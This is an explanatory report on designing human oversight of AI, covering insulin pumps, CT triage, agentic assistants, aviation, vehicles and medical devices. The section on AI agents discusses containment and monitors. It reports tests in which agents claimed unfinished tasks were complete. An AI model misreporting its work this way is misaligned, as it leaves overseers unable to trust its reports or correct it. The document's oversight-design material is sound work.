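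Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, radiology and automated insulin delivery. The insulin example is useful for engineers because the machine can harm its user by running or by stopping. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from outside the body to control blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the dose that a pump delivers, often while the user is asleep. Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

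| Part | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep glucose within a target range | Prevent severe lows and ketoacidosis |
| Technology | Sensor, dosing algorithm, pump | Alarms, trend display, delivery log |
| People | The person with diabetes, who enters meals | The same person or a parent; later, clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers |
| Organisation | Care team that prescribes and configures the system | Quarterly reviews, incident reports |

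The same person appears in both columns because the columns describe roles. This fits poorly with the AI Act, which, according to Lauber-Rönsberg, does not require end users in a private context to carry out human oversight. A manufacturer therefore cannot count on an employer to train and relieve this overseer, who may be a parent without medical education, so the product has to provide more of the support.

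The oversight layer can have several levels. Real-time overseers correct or stop single outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look at many outputs together and change the model, the settings or staff training. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts, for instance by requiring a hospital to have a model retrained. In the hiring example, filling in the framework's template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is only modest evidence that the template works, because members of the group that wrote it also filled it in.

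### One bad reading at night

The architecture lists the parts, and the process describes how they interact in what engineers call a control loop. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The intervention changes the task, and they then monitor the result.

Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. a man rolls onto his glucose sensor. The pressure makes it read far too low, a known fault called a compression low. The algorithm cuts his insulin, which would be right if the reading were correct. An alarm wakes him, and his phone shows 55 mg/dL (below 70 is low) with an arrow pointing steeply down.

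He is neither shaky nor sweating, so he doubts the number and pricks his finger for a blood test, which gives 120. He could accept the cut, enter a dose himself, change the target for a few hours or turn the automation off. He turns it off, and the pump returns to a preset rate that his clinician chose. He also moves off the sensor, and after a while the reading climbs back to normal, which confirms his diagnosis.

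At the systemic level, his clinician notices during the next quarterly review that the algorithm often cuts insulin in the middle of the night, and suggests that he wear the sensor elsewhere on his body. If logs from many users show the same pattern, the manufacturer can change how the algorithm treats sudden drops.

This example also has a weakness that a team could miss when filling in the template. The alarm did the monitoring while the man slept, but it used the same sensor as the algorithm. If the sensor reads falsely low, the alarm only wakes him unnecessarily. If it reads falsely high, the algorithm may deliver too much insulin while the alarm stays silent. The sensor belongs to the task layer and the alarm to the oversight layer, so they look independent in the template. The team should trace every signal the overseer receives back to its origin, and provide at least one that does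 not depend on the component being supervised. The finger-prick test provides such a signal, but the man has to be awake to use it.

### What the overseer has to see

Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for monitoring. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A dashboard that shows a correct warning in small print on its third tab meets the first precondition but can fail the other two.

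Uncertainty is hard to display well. The CT tool's score of 3% should mean that about 3 in 100 scans with this score contain a bleed. Engineers call the score calibrated when that holds. If the team checked calibration only on sharp scans, the score may be wrong for blurred ones, where the radiologist needs it most. An explanation, such as a coloured overlay on the suspect region, does not necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues list misleading overlays and poorly calibrated confidence scores among the ways oversight technology fails.

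The team therefore needs a way to detect when the tool is being used outside its operating conditions that does not rely on the model's own confidence. For the CT tool, software could compare the scanner type, image settings and patient's age with the data the team used to validate the model. A message such as "This scanner was not in the validation data" gives the radiologist a reason to distrust the score even if the model's confidence is high.

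The display also needs to show when a result is missing. Sometimes a scan never reaches the AI server. If the worklist then shows no flag, the radiologist sees the same thing as for a healthy patient. "No bleed found" and "not analysed" should look different, just as a glucose display should clearly show when it has lost the sensor's signal.

### Alarms and their thresholds

With an alarm, the overseer does not have to watch constantly, but somebody has to choose the threshold at which it sounds. A more sensitive alarm catches more emergencies but also gives more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. The table compares two thresholds for the glucose alarm over 1,000 nights, where glucose falls dangerously low on 10 of them. All figures are invented.

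| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous nights on which it sounds | 9.5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms on the other 990 nights | 49.5 (5%) | 9.9 (1%) |
| Share of alarms to which the user responds | 70% | 95% |
| Dangerous nights on which he responds | 6.65 | 7.6 |

The sensitive alarm is better on the first row, but about five in six of its alarms are false. If this makes the user sleep through 30% of the alarms, he is less safe than with the strict alarm. The result depends on the third row, which engineers cannot get from a data sheet and have to learn by observing people who have lived with the alarm for weeks.

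Engineers can also use more than one alarm threshold. Insulin systems use vibration, colours and sounds that grow louder, so the alarm can start quietly for a slow decline and loudly for a rapid one. The alarm's wording also matters, because a half-awake person who reads "Low glucose" has to work out the rest, while "Reading dropped unusually fast: check with a finger prick" suggests what to do.

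### Override, reversal and stop

Article 14 mentions overriding, reversing and stopping, which need different designs. Overriding an output means replacing it before or while it takes effect, as the man does if he enters his own dose. Reversing it means undoing an effect that has already occurred. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, so he can only counteract it by eating sugar. For each kind of output, the team should establish whether anyone can undo it, and until when. If reversal is impossible, the overseer needs a chance to act earlier.

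A stop ends the function altogether, which can itself be dangerous. Suppose the insulin system has a single button that stops the pump. Alarmed by the false low reading, the man presses it at 2:45 and sleeps until 7:00. The button works as specified, but pumps normally deliver only fast-acting insulin, so after more than four hours little of it is left in his body, and he may be on the way to ketoacidosis.

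A better design has two commands. "Pause insulin" is for a real low, and it expires after, say, an hour unless he renews it, because the pause is safe only for a while. "Turn automation off" returns the pump to its preset rate, which suits a faulty sensor but would make a real low worse. Neither state is always safe, so the team has to define a safe state for each type of failure, how long it stays safe, and what must happen next.

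Air traffic control has a similar problem, because aircraft in flight cannot stop while a computer restarts. Gaube and colleagues report that many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functionality to land every aircraft as soon as possible. Controllers therefore reach the safe state only after a procedure that may take a long time, and the equipment they need for it must work when the main system does not.

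A stop command also needs protection from the fault it is meant to deal with. If it runs through the same software as the faulty function, both may fail together. Attackers may also target it, since anyone who can remotely stop a thousand pumps can injure all the people who depend on them.

### Passing control between machine and person

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development. A system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. To intervene, the controller must be able to observe the system's state and change it.

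The specification treats a transfer of control as two linked processes: one party takes over the points at which it can control the system (engagement), and the other releases them (disengagement). The transfer uses resources and may involve uncertainty while it is under way. If the machine releases control before the person has taken over, nobody is in control, while in the reverse order the person and the machine may give conflicting commands. The table applies these ideas to the insulin system, using illustrative states that do not come from the specification.

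| State | Who sets the dose | What the display must show | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The algorithm | Glucose, trend, insulin still active | The user turns automation off, or the sensor fails |
| Handover | Nobody; the pump runs at the preset rate | The reason, and how soon he should respond | He confirms that he has taken over |
| Manual | The user | That automation is off | He turns it on again after checking the sensor |
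| Paused | Nobody; the pump delivers nothing | Time since the last insulin | He resumes, or the timer runs out |

The handover state is the easiest one for teams to forget. Without it, the system would switch straight from automatic to manual when the sensor fails, even if the user is asleep. During handover, the pump runs at the preset rate until he confirms, and if he doesn't, the alarm can get louder and then call a relative. The preset rate only allows more time for a response, so the team still has to apply the time test to whoever responds.

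Under the framework, he needs enough situation awareness for a safe transfer, meaning that he understands what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Pressing "confirm" does not prove that he does. The handover screen could therefore show the last few hours of glucose and insulin and the reason for the alarm, so that he does not have to search for them.

### Logs that explain an intervention

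"Automation off, 02:52" is a poor log entry. An investigator can't tell from it whether the man turned the automation off because of a false reading, by mistake or because the alarm annoyed him. To reconstruct the event, she needs the sensor reading, the dose the algorithm had planned, any limit that constrained it, what the screen displayed, when the alarm sounded and what he did next. She also needs the software version and settings in use at the time, since an update may have changed them since then.

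For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues suggest recording intermediate results such as wind estimates, so that experts can trace why a predicted flight path was wrong. They also mention replay tools that show an incident as it unfolded. Designers should pay particular attention to cases in which the overseer does nothing. If she sees a warning and dismisses it, the log has to contain both, or it will look as if she never received the warning.

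Even a good log has gaps. Data may fail to synchronise, and the insulin system has no record of its user's long run unless he enters it. One practical test is whether somebody who was not there can explain the intervention from the log.

### What overseers asked for

A team can build all these parts and still produce a job that people dislike and do badly. Faas and colleagues also used their workshops on supervising an AI grader to explore what an interface should offer. The twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, had all graded students' work before. They worked in four groups of three, two made up of computer science students and two of psychology researchers. In one two-hour session they supervised the grader and discussed what they needed, and in another they designed an interface on paper.

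When checking every answer proved infeasible, participants suggested focusing on some, such as answers with zero or full marks, or those from students just below the pass mark. Some preferred to check the answers that were easiest or most fun. That may keep an overseer motivated, but it could miss the AI's worst errors.

Faas and colleagues identified four user requirements. Participants wanted to understand their role, to understand the AI's abilities and decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people and the AI. The first requirement directly affected the designs. One participant fell back into grading because the page looked like an ordinary exam. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer so that users would not grade everything again.

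The researchers then derived twelve design considerations by combining these findings with SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives mastery and autonomy, and is relational and tolerable.

| What changes in the work | Considerations | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Variety of skills; meaningfulness of oversight | Borderline cases appear in their own area |
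| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | The screen shows the AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomy | Choice of timing; choice of method | Users can save an answer for later or sort the answers |
| Relationships | With peers; with the people affected; with the AI | Users share odd answers on a "Board of Shame" |
| Tolerable demands | Avoiding overload; avoiding role conflict | Users ask the AI to re-evaluate answers and do not grade them themselves |

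Some of these considerations conflict. Participants imagined the AI as a colleague they could share responsibility with, and one group gave it the form of a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may satisfy a social need but increase bias and over-reliance. This seems a bad trade-off for oversight, since the person is there to notice when the AI is wrong.

The study is a good source of questions for a design review, but it does not show that any of the interfaces work. They were only designs on paper, and nobody measured whether they would help users find more errors. The grading task also had no emergencies, so an interface that lets people put a case aside for later is better suited to grading exams than to responding to falling blood glucose.

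### When the system is an agent

The designs so far assume an output that somebody can inspect and correct. An AI agent, however, pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools such as email on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. If the leader had to approve every action, she might as well do the work herself, but a periodic review would often come too late.

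The harm may not be visible in any single action either. The agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the declined requests could come from students who need supervision. An overseer who checked each refusal separately could approve them all and miss the pattern.

*Regulating AI Agents* explains why the usual emergency controls may also fail. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody has foreseen those events, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which doesn't exist once an email has been sent. The paper criticises Article 14(4) for assuming that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

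Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. The entries for the research leader's agent are illustrative.

| Content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail and arrange meetings |
| Authorisation boundaries | Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
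| Considerations for unclear cases | Supervising students matters more than talking to journalists |
| Escalation triggers | Ask her before declining a third student request in one week |

The agent then works within this agenda. Afterwards the supervisor inspects what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda for the next round. Escalation triggers call her in while the agent is working, so the proposal supplements real-time oversight.

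An agenda needs mechanisms that make the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Alignment shapes how the model responds to the agenda, internal containment restricts what the agent can do from within its decision process, and external containment uses outside barriers such as network limits and monitors. If the manuscript rule is only an instruction, it depends on the agent's compliance. A mail server that holds back every attachment to an outside address works even if the agent ignores the instruction. Engineers should use such external barriers for any action that nobody can undo.

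The inspection needs suitable logs. Baum and colleagues point out that a million machine-readable justifications are useless if no human can read them. They also cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. The log should therefore come from the mail server and the calendar, with the agent's own account as a supplement at most.

### Objections to anticipatory oversight

Critics can object that this approach depends on foresight just as much as a kill switch does. The research leader can write a trigger for student requests only if she has already thought that the agent might neglect students. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda will be complete and rely on repeated revision to improve it. That is reasonable when early mistakes do little harm, but it does not help the colleague whose confidential manuscript leaked in the first round. The team would have to forbid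 actions with severe consequences, or require approval for them, from the start and accept that the agent will be less useful.

Escalation also brings back the alarm problem. If the agent handles 40 messages an hour and refers one in ten to its owner, she spends 12 minutes of every hour on them at three minutes each. She might start approving messages without reading them if the triggers were more sensitive, but with fewer triggers she would miss the cases she wrote them to catch.

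Baum and colleagues discuss the risk of an illusion of control. Agendas, inspection records and revisions can make an impressive file even if nobody controls the agent. They argue that their conditions make this illusion easier to recognise, but concede that the conditions don't prevent it. Supervision also takes time and attention that a person without support won't have. People affected by the agent, such as the students, need recognised standing and resources to challenge what it does.

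Another objection is that the research leader may write a careful agenda and, through bad luck, still face a harm she could not have foreseen. Under the proposal she remains answerable, meaning she owes those affected an explanation but does not necessarily deserve blame. If the mechanism failed to enforce a sound agenda, the provider is answerable too. The distinction between being answerable and deserving blame is clear in philosophy, but an employer looking for someone to discipline may not observe it.

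The account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It does not yet cover agents that negotiate with each other, several people sharing oversight, or an institution in charge instead of a person, so it excludes many commercial uses.

It is also uncertain how far the approach satisfies the law. Baum and colleagues argue that it is compatible with Article 14 because writing and revising the agenda are part of the agent's operation. But the article lists overriding and stopping among the overseer's abilities, so a provider of a high-risk agent would be unwise to offer an agenda without those controls. Baum and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until technology can meet the conditions for it.

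## How do aviation, road vehicles and medical devices assign supervision?

The designer of a stop button has to make assumptions about the person who will press it, such as that she is awake or knows what the machine is doing. Civil aviation, road transport and medicine each have a method that settles these assumptions early, then leads to an analysis, a set of documents and a regulator's decision. Aviation starts from how much authority the user keeps, road transport from who drives when the automation cannot, and medicine from the tasks a user might get wrong.

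### Aviation: how much authority the user keeps

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules, sorts AI-based systems into levels in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The levels build on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions, which range from gathering information to carrying out an action. EASA adds the authority of the end user, who may be a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer. Authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

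| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A Augmentation | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Traffic detection on a cockpit display |
| 1B Assistance | Helps the user choose | Full | Proposal for a diversion route |
| 2A Cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B Collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
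| 3A Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; an alert calls the user in | Limited | Fleet of drones with one operator |
| 3B Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | Flight without a pilot |

At Level 2A, the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the pilot can still intervene in every action, but the AI makes some decisions relatively independently. At Level 3A, nobody monitors the AI continuously, and the operator overrides it only when safety or security requires it.

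Level 2A covers two situations that Baum and Laux would separate. If the pilot decides on the approach and the AI then configures the aircraft, the AI does not act until she decides, so she is a gate. If the AI decides to continue an automatic landing and she may abort it, she is a switch. EASA gives her full authority in both cases because she can overrule the system at any time. But a team that knows only the level does not know whether the AI will proceed if she fails to react.

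The applicant, usually the manufacturer, classifies its own system and must justify the result. It considers whole tasks that the user performs with the AI, because dividing the system into small functions would produce some that no pilot is supposed to watch, and the level would be too high. When several levels fit, the highest one applies, and in case of doubt the applicant should assume the higher one. The level then stays fixed, so a system that only suggests routes during cruise but can configure the aircraft for landing is Level 2 for the whole flight.

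EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. This level covers AI that gathers and analyses information but does not interact directly with a user and has no link to decisions.

The level describes the user's authority, not her attention. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from the same month, describes a system by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would make the system Level 1B. A tired crew could still take the first option on the screen every time. EASA warns in its concept paper that this kind of automation bias can cause errors, and expects them to become more likely as systems move from 1B to 2A and 2B.

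### Who does what in the cockpit

The applicant first lists every end user, with their role, their responsibilities, and the training and skill that the design assumes. It then lists each user's goals and tasks when using the AI. An EASA applicant would therefore list the driver, who was missing from PAISE's system model, in the first step.

The applicant uses these lists to write a concept of operations, which describes how people will operate the system. It contains the operating conditions, the known risks and a set of scenarios told from the user's point of view. Some scenarios should show the AI performing worse than expected, so the team has to think about the pilot's job in those situations before building anything.

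The document also records the function allocation between the human and the AI. In one of EASA's examples, a pilot and an AI share control during a descent. The AI manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not touch the throttle. A task may pass from one to the other, but only one of them may perform it at a time.

EASA uses "allocation scheme" for all the tasks the AI could be asked to do, and "allocation pattern" for the tasks it is doing at the moment. The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At 2A the designers also fix the patterns in advance, while at 2B the pattern can change in flight, for instance when a busy pilot tells the AI to handle communication until landing. This creates a new risk, because the pilot may believe that the AI is doing a task that is still hers. EASA therefore wants the applicant to make sure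 that she can always tell which pattern is active and which tasks it gives to whom.

The safety assessment starts from the concept of operations. Engineers examine how each function could fail and assign it an assurance level, which determines how strictly the team must develop it. In aircraft, levels A and B are for the most dangerous failures. EASA says it will initially not accept AI components with parts at level A or B if they use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. For unsupervised learning, which has no labels, it will accept only level D, near the bottom. These limits apply to both Level 1 and Level 2 AI systems. They resemble the order of risk controls, since EASA restricts where AI may operate before it considers how well a pilot could watch it.

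### Supervision in both directions

The human-factors objectives become more demanding as the user gives up authority. For Level 1A, EASA considers existing interface rules sufficient. For large aeroplanes, the main one is CS 25.1302, which requires a flight deck that helps crews avoid errors and manage those they make. At Level 1B the applicant must also address explanations, and at Level 2, human-machine teamwork.

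An explanation has to come at the right time. If an AI can lower the landing gear, it should inform the crew beforehand, because this changes how the aircraft flies. A long explanation is useless in an emergency, so the system can give it later. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a "latent" explanation, since a pilot who knows how a system usually behaves can often work out why it acted.

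When procedures require someone to check a decision, the AI must ask the user to validate it. This copies the "two man rule" of today's cockpits and control rooms, where a colleague confirms certain actions. The user needs enough time to intervene, given how much she has to read and how critical the action is. EASA also recognises that a pilot who has to acknowledge and approve more of the machine's actions has more chances to press the wrong control.

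Under other objectives, the AI checks the pilot's decisions. In a complex situation, it should detect a poor plan, propose a better one and explain why, but also accept the pilot's refusal. When time is short, it should detect poor decisions, alert the pilot and help. EASA suggests that the AI could recognise when time is short from the phase of flight, the pace of the pilot's inputs or stress in the pilot's voice.

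This could help a pilot who has become fixated on one solution. But the AI can recognise a poor decision only if it has assessed the situation correctly. If its assessment is wrong, it would be urging a mistake on someone under stress. EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the agency's objectives. A more modest objective concerns spoken interfaces, which can fail in a noisy cockpit. The user must be able to switch speech off, and the system must then provide the same information another way.

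### What EASA sees, and what is binding

An applicant who follows the concept paper can show EASA a classification with reasons, a concept of operations, a safety assessment and records of how users took part. The applicant should involve user representatives from planning to certification. The applicant must also provide a way to record the AI's inputs and outputs and its interaction with the user. On board an aircraft, the memory that stores these records has to survive a crash. After an accident, investigators should be able to tell from the records when cooperation between the AI and the user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the user did at her workstation.

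EU rules for air traffic control require a safety assessment that covers the people affected by a change, but contain no human-factors requirements for equipment design.

The concept paper is guidance, although EASA may use parts of it in a particular certification project. EASA is also developing binding rules, partly to respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says on the proposal's page that the specifications are meant for the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act and could later extend to others. AVweb reports that they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists or cooperates with people. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

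A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to write this general framework into the rules for individual domains (Bailey, 2025). In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, and the consultation ended on 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. A company developing a drone fleet with one operator therefore has only proposed guidance to work from.

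In its conference paper, EASA advises other authorities to ask applicants whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". It adds that simply putting a human in the loop is not enough.

### Road vehicles: who drives when the automation cannot

SAE J3016, published by an engineering association and last revised in 2021, divides driving automation into six levels. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them. The level depends on who does each part and who performs the fallback, which means taking over or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions.

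| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | User, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within its operating conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, on any road a person could drive | System | System |

The motorway emergency brake belongs to Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment and the driver does the driving. A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may behave the same on an ordinary trip, but the person in each has a different job. At Level 2 she must watch the road even if the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. At Level 3 she may look away, provided she remains receptive, meaning able to notice and respond to a request to take over. She is also expected to react to an obvious failure elsewhere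 in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre.

J3016 defines terms and does not require or forbid anything. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A Level 2 car therefore remains Level 2 even if its driver reads a book, as one would expect a driver to do in Level 3.

### Putting a number on human control

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 deals with harm from faulty electronics and software in road vehicles. The development team lists the ways a function could go wrong, combines each with a driving situation, and rates the resulting event on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the situation arises, and controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm.

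| Class | Meaning | Share who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The person in control can be someone other than the car's driver. If the emergency brake stops the car on a clear motorway, the rating depends on whether the drivers behind can avoid a collision.

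The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict development must be. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. If an event could kill someone and the situation occurs on almost every trip, a C3 rating requires ASIL D, the strictest level, while C2 requires ASIL C and C1 requires ASIL B. An engineer who overestimates drivers' ability to control the event will therefore develop the electronics less strictly than the danger requires.

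The evidence behind such a rating can be thin. An informative annex to the standard treats a test in which all 20 participants succeed as reasonable support for C2. By the calculation used for the CT scans, that result supports a success rate of at least about 86% with 95% confidence. C2 begins at 90%, which would take 29 successes in a row to support. For C1, about 300 people would all have to succeed, and the annex accepts that such a test may not be feasible and that teams will rely on expert judgement.

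ISO 26262 also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, has a licence and obeys traffic law. This is reasonable for a brake or a steering motor, but not for a Level 3 car, whose user may lawfully be watching a film when something breaks. A cautious team would not rely on the user to respond at all and would rate the event C3, so the car would have to handle the failure by itself.

The team records the ratings in a hazard analysis and risk assessment and derives safety goals from it. These documents normally stay with the manufacturer, and a regulator sees them only if a law, such as a UN regulation, requires it.

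### When people use it wrongly

A car can also cause harm when every part works as designed, for instance because low sun blinds the camera. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers these weaknesses in the intended function as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which its users divide into two kinds. In direct misuse, the driver triggers the problem, for example by switching on a motorway function on a country road. In indirect misuse, she makes a problem harder to control. A Level 2 driver who stops watching will correct the next steering error late, even though she did not cause it. Watching a television show, as in the Tempe crash, would be indirect misuse.

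The team then looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, changes the function or restricts its use, and tests for cases that nobody has thought of. It documents the intended function and the triggering conditions, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not cover deliberate tampering.

ISO 21448 thus partly corrects ISO 26262's assumption that the driver behaves well. But both standards leave the team to estimate how many drivers will stop watching and for how long. This is difficult because the answer depends on how well the car drives, and nobody has used the car day to day for a year before it goes on sale.

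### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at Level 3 on motorway-like roads. It limited these systems to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Its most important parts for supervision are the transition demand, which is the car's signal for the driver to take over, and the minimum-risk manoeuvre, which stops the car if the driver does not.

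| Time since the transition demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Warn the driver and suspend films and other activities on its built-in screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre if she has not responded |
| Until standstill | Slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on |

In the first 10 seconds after the system requests a takeover, a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres. If the driver does not respond, stopping at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The system therefore has to drive safely for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the request. For foreseeable events, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before getting there even if nobody reacts.

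Between requests, the car checks that the driver is available to respond. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and the driver must have met at least two separate criteria for availability in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning. It also issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt.

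After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre without waiting the 10 seconds. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or evade without waiting for the driver. The regulation therefore relies on the driver for problems that develop slowly. Its weak point is the end of the manoeuvre, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

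To obtain approval, the manufacturer explains its safety concept to an approval authority and demonstrates the car on a track and on the road. Part of the documentation may stay with the manufacturer, where the authority can inspect it. Each car carries a data recorder that stores when the system was on, when it issued a takeover request and whether the driver responded, so investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was driving.

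### How long do people need?

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that measured how long people took to resume control. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, and the means of individual experimental conditions ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. People reacted more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request to take over came with a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

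Regulation No. 157 allows 10 seconds, well above the 2.7-second average, but a safety limit also has to suit drivers who are much slower than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers in a simulator take as long as they liked to resume control. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds with a reading task. Times ranged from roughly 2 to 26 seconds, so the slowest drivers needed more than twice the permitted time. A real car approved under the regulation would have started braking before they were ready.

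The studies usually stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or a pedal or switches the automation off. This covers the noticing and acting in the time test for overseers, but the driver may not yet have understood the situation. She can grab the wheel within two seconds because the alarm startled her and only then begin to look for the problem. Simulator participants also know that something is going to happen, whereas a commuter may not have seen a transition demand for months.

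The 10-second limit for taking over is defensible mainly because the car can stop by itself if the driver does not take over in time. Some drivers would need longer to regain control, so a system that could not stop by itself would need a much longer limit, or a driver who watches the road.

### Newer UN rules

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and, if not, to give increasingly urgent warnings. The car therefore has to support the driver's attention, whereas engineers applying ISO 26262 could assume it.

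In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft of more general rules for automated driving, which are not limited to lane keeping on motorways. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations plans to vote on the draft in June. The rules could not take effect before about the turn of the year, so Regulation No. 157 is still the binding UN text for Level 3 cars. The draft relies less on fixed figures for one function. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and report on how their vehicles perform on the road. This suits vehicles that differ widely, but an authority will find it harder to judge an argument about whether users can take over than to check a time limit.

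### Medical devices: which tasks must not go wrong

Medical device makers have no common scale of automation like those for aircraft and cars. The human's role follows from the intended use that the manufacturer declares. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this role unusually clearly in its device category for software that triages scans. The software may notify clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not mark a location in the original image or remove a case from the reading queue. The normal process of reading scans remains the default for every patient.

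The CT tool from the earlier examples would not fit this category because it highlights suspect regions. If it were also claimed to detect or diagnose bleeds, it would need evidence that doctors benefit from those marks. In this category, a radiologist still reads every scan, which gives patients some protection from a missed bleed but does little for a patient whose scan waits while flagged ones are read first.

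The main method for designing the user's part is usability engineering, as set out in IEC 62366-1, a 2015 international standard amended in 2020. The manufacturer begins with a use specification, which records who will use the device, on whom, where and for what. The team then identifies how users might misread the display or press the wrong control, which hazards could result, and in which scenarios. It uses these findings to develop the interface, tests it and keeps the results in a usability engineering file. The manufacturer manages risk in parallel under another standard, ISO 14971.

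A use error is an action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term does not imply blame, and a confusing screen can cause the error. Deliberate violations that no interface could reasonably prevent count as abnormal use, and the standard does not cover their assessment.

### From a use error to a test

In the United States, manufacturers usually present this work as a use-related risk analysis. They examine each step of using the device, the possible errors and the harm that could follow. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. The table gives three illustrative rows for the insulin system.

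| Critical task | Use error | Possible harm | Change to the design | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a low-glucose alarm | The user sleeps through it | Seizure | The alarm gets louder, then calls a relative | Alarm at night in the user's own bedroom |
| Recognise a false reading | He pauses insulin although his glucose is normal | Ketoacidosis | The pause expires; the screen asks for a finger prick | Scenario with a false low |
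| Restart the automation | He restarts it with a faulty sensor | Too much insulin | Sensor check before restart | Scenario with a drifting sensor |

The FDA classifies a task as critical based on how serious the harm could be, regardless of how likely the error is, because nobody can accurately estimate the probability of most use errors before the device is in use. A medical device team therefore cannot drop a false reading from its analysis by claiming that 99% of users would spot it. ISO 26262, by contrast, allows engineers to lower the requirements on the machine based on an estimate of what people can do.

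Formative tests take place while the design can still change. A few people with diabetes might try the alarm on a mock-up, and if three of them think "pause" means that the automation pauses, the team renames the button. In a summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation, participants perform realistic tasks on the final interface without help from the person running the session. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The insulin system would probably have three groups (adults who manage their own diabetes, parents, and the clinicians who configure the pump), for a total of at least 45 people.

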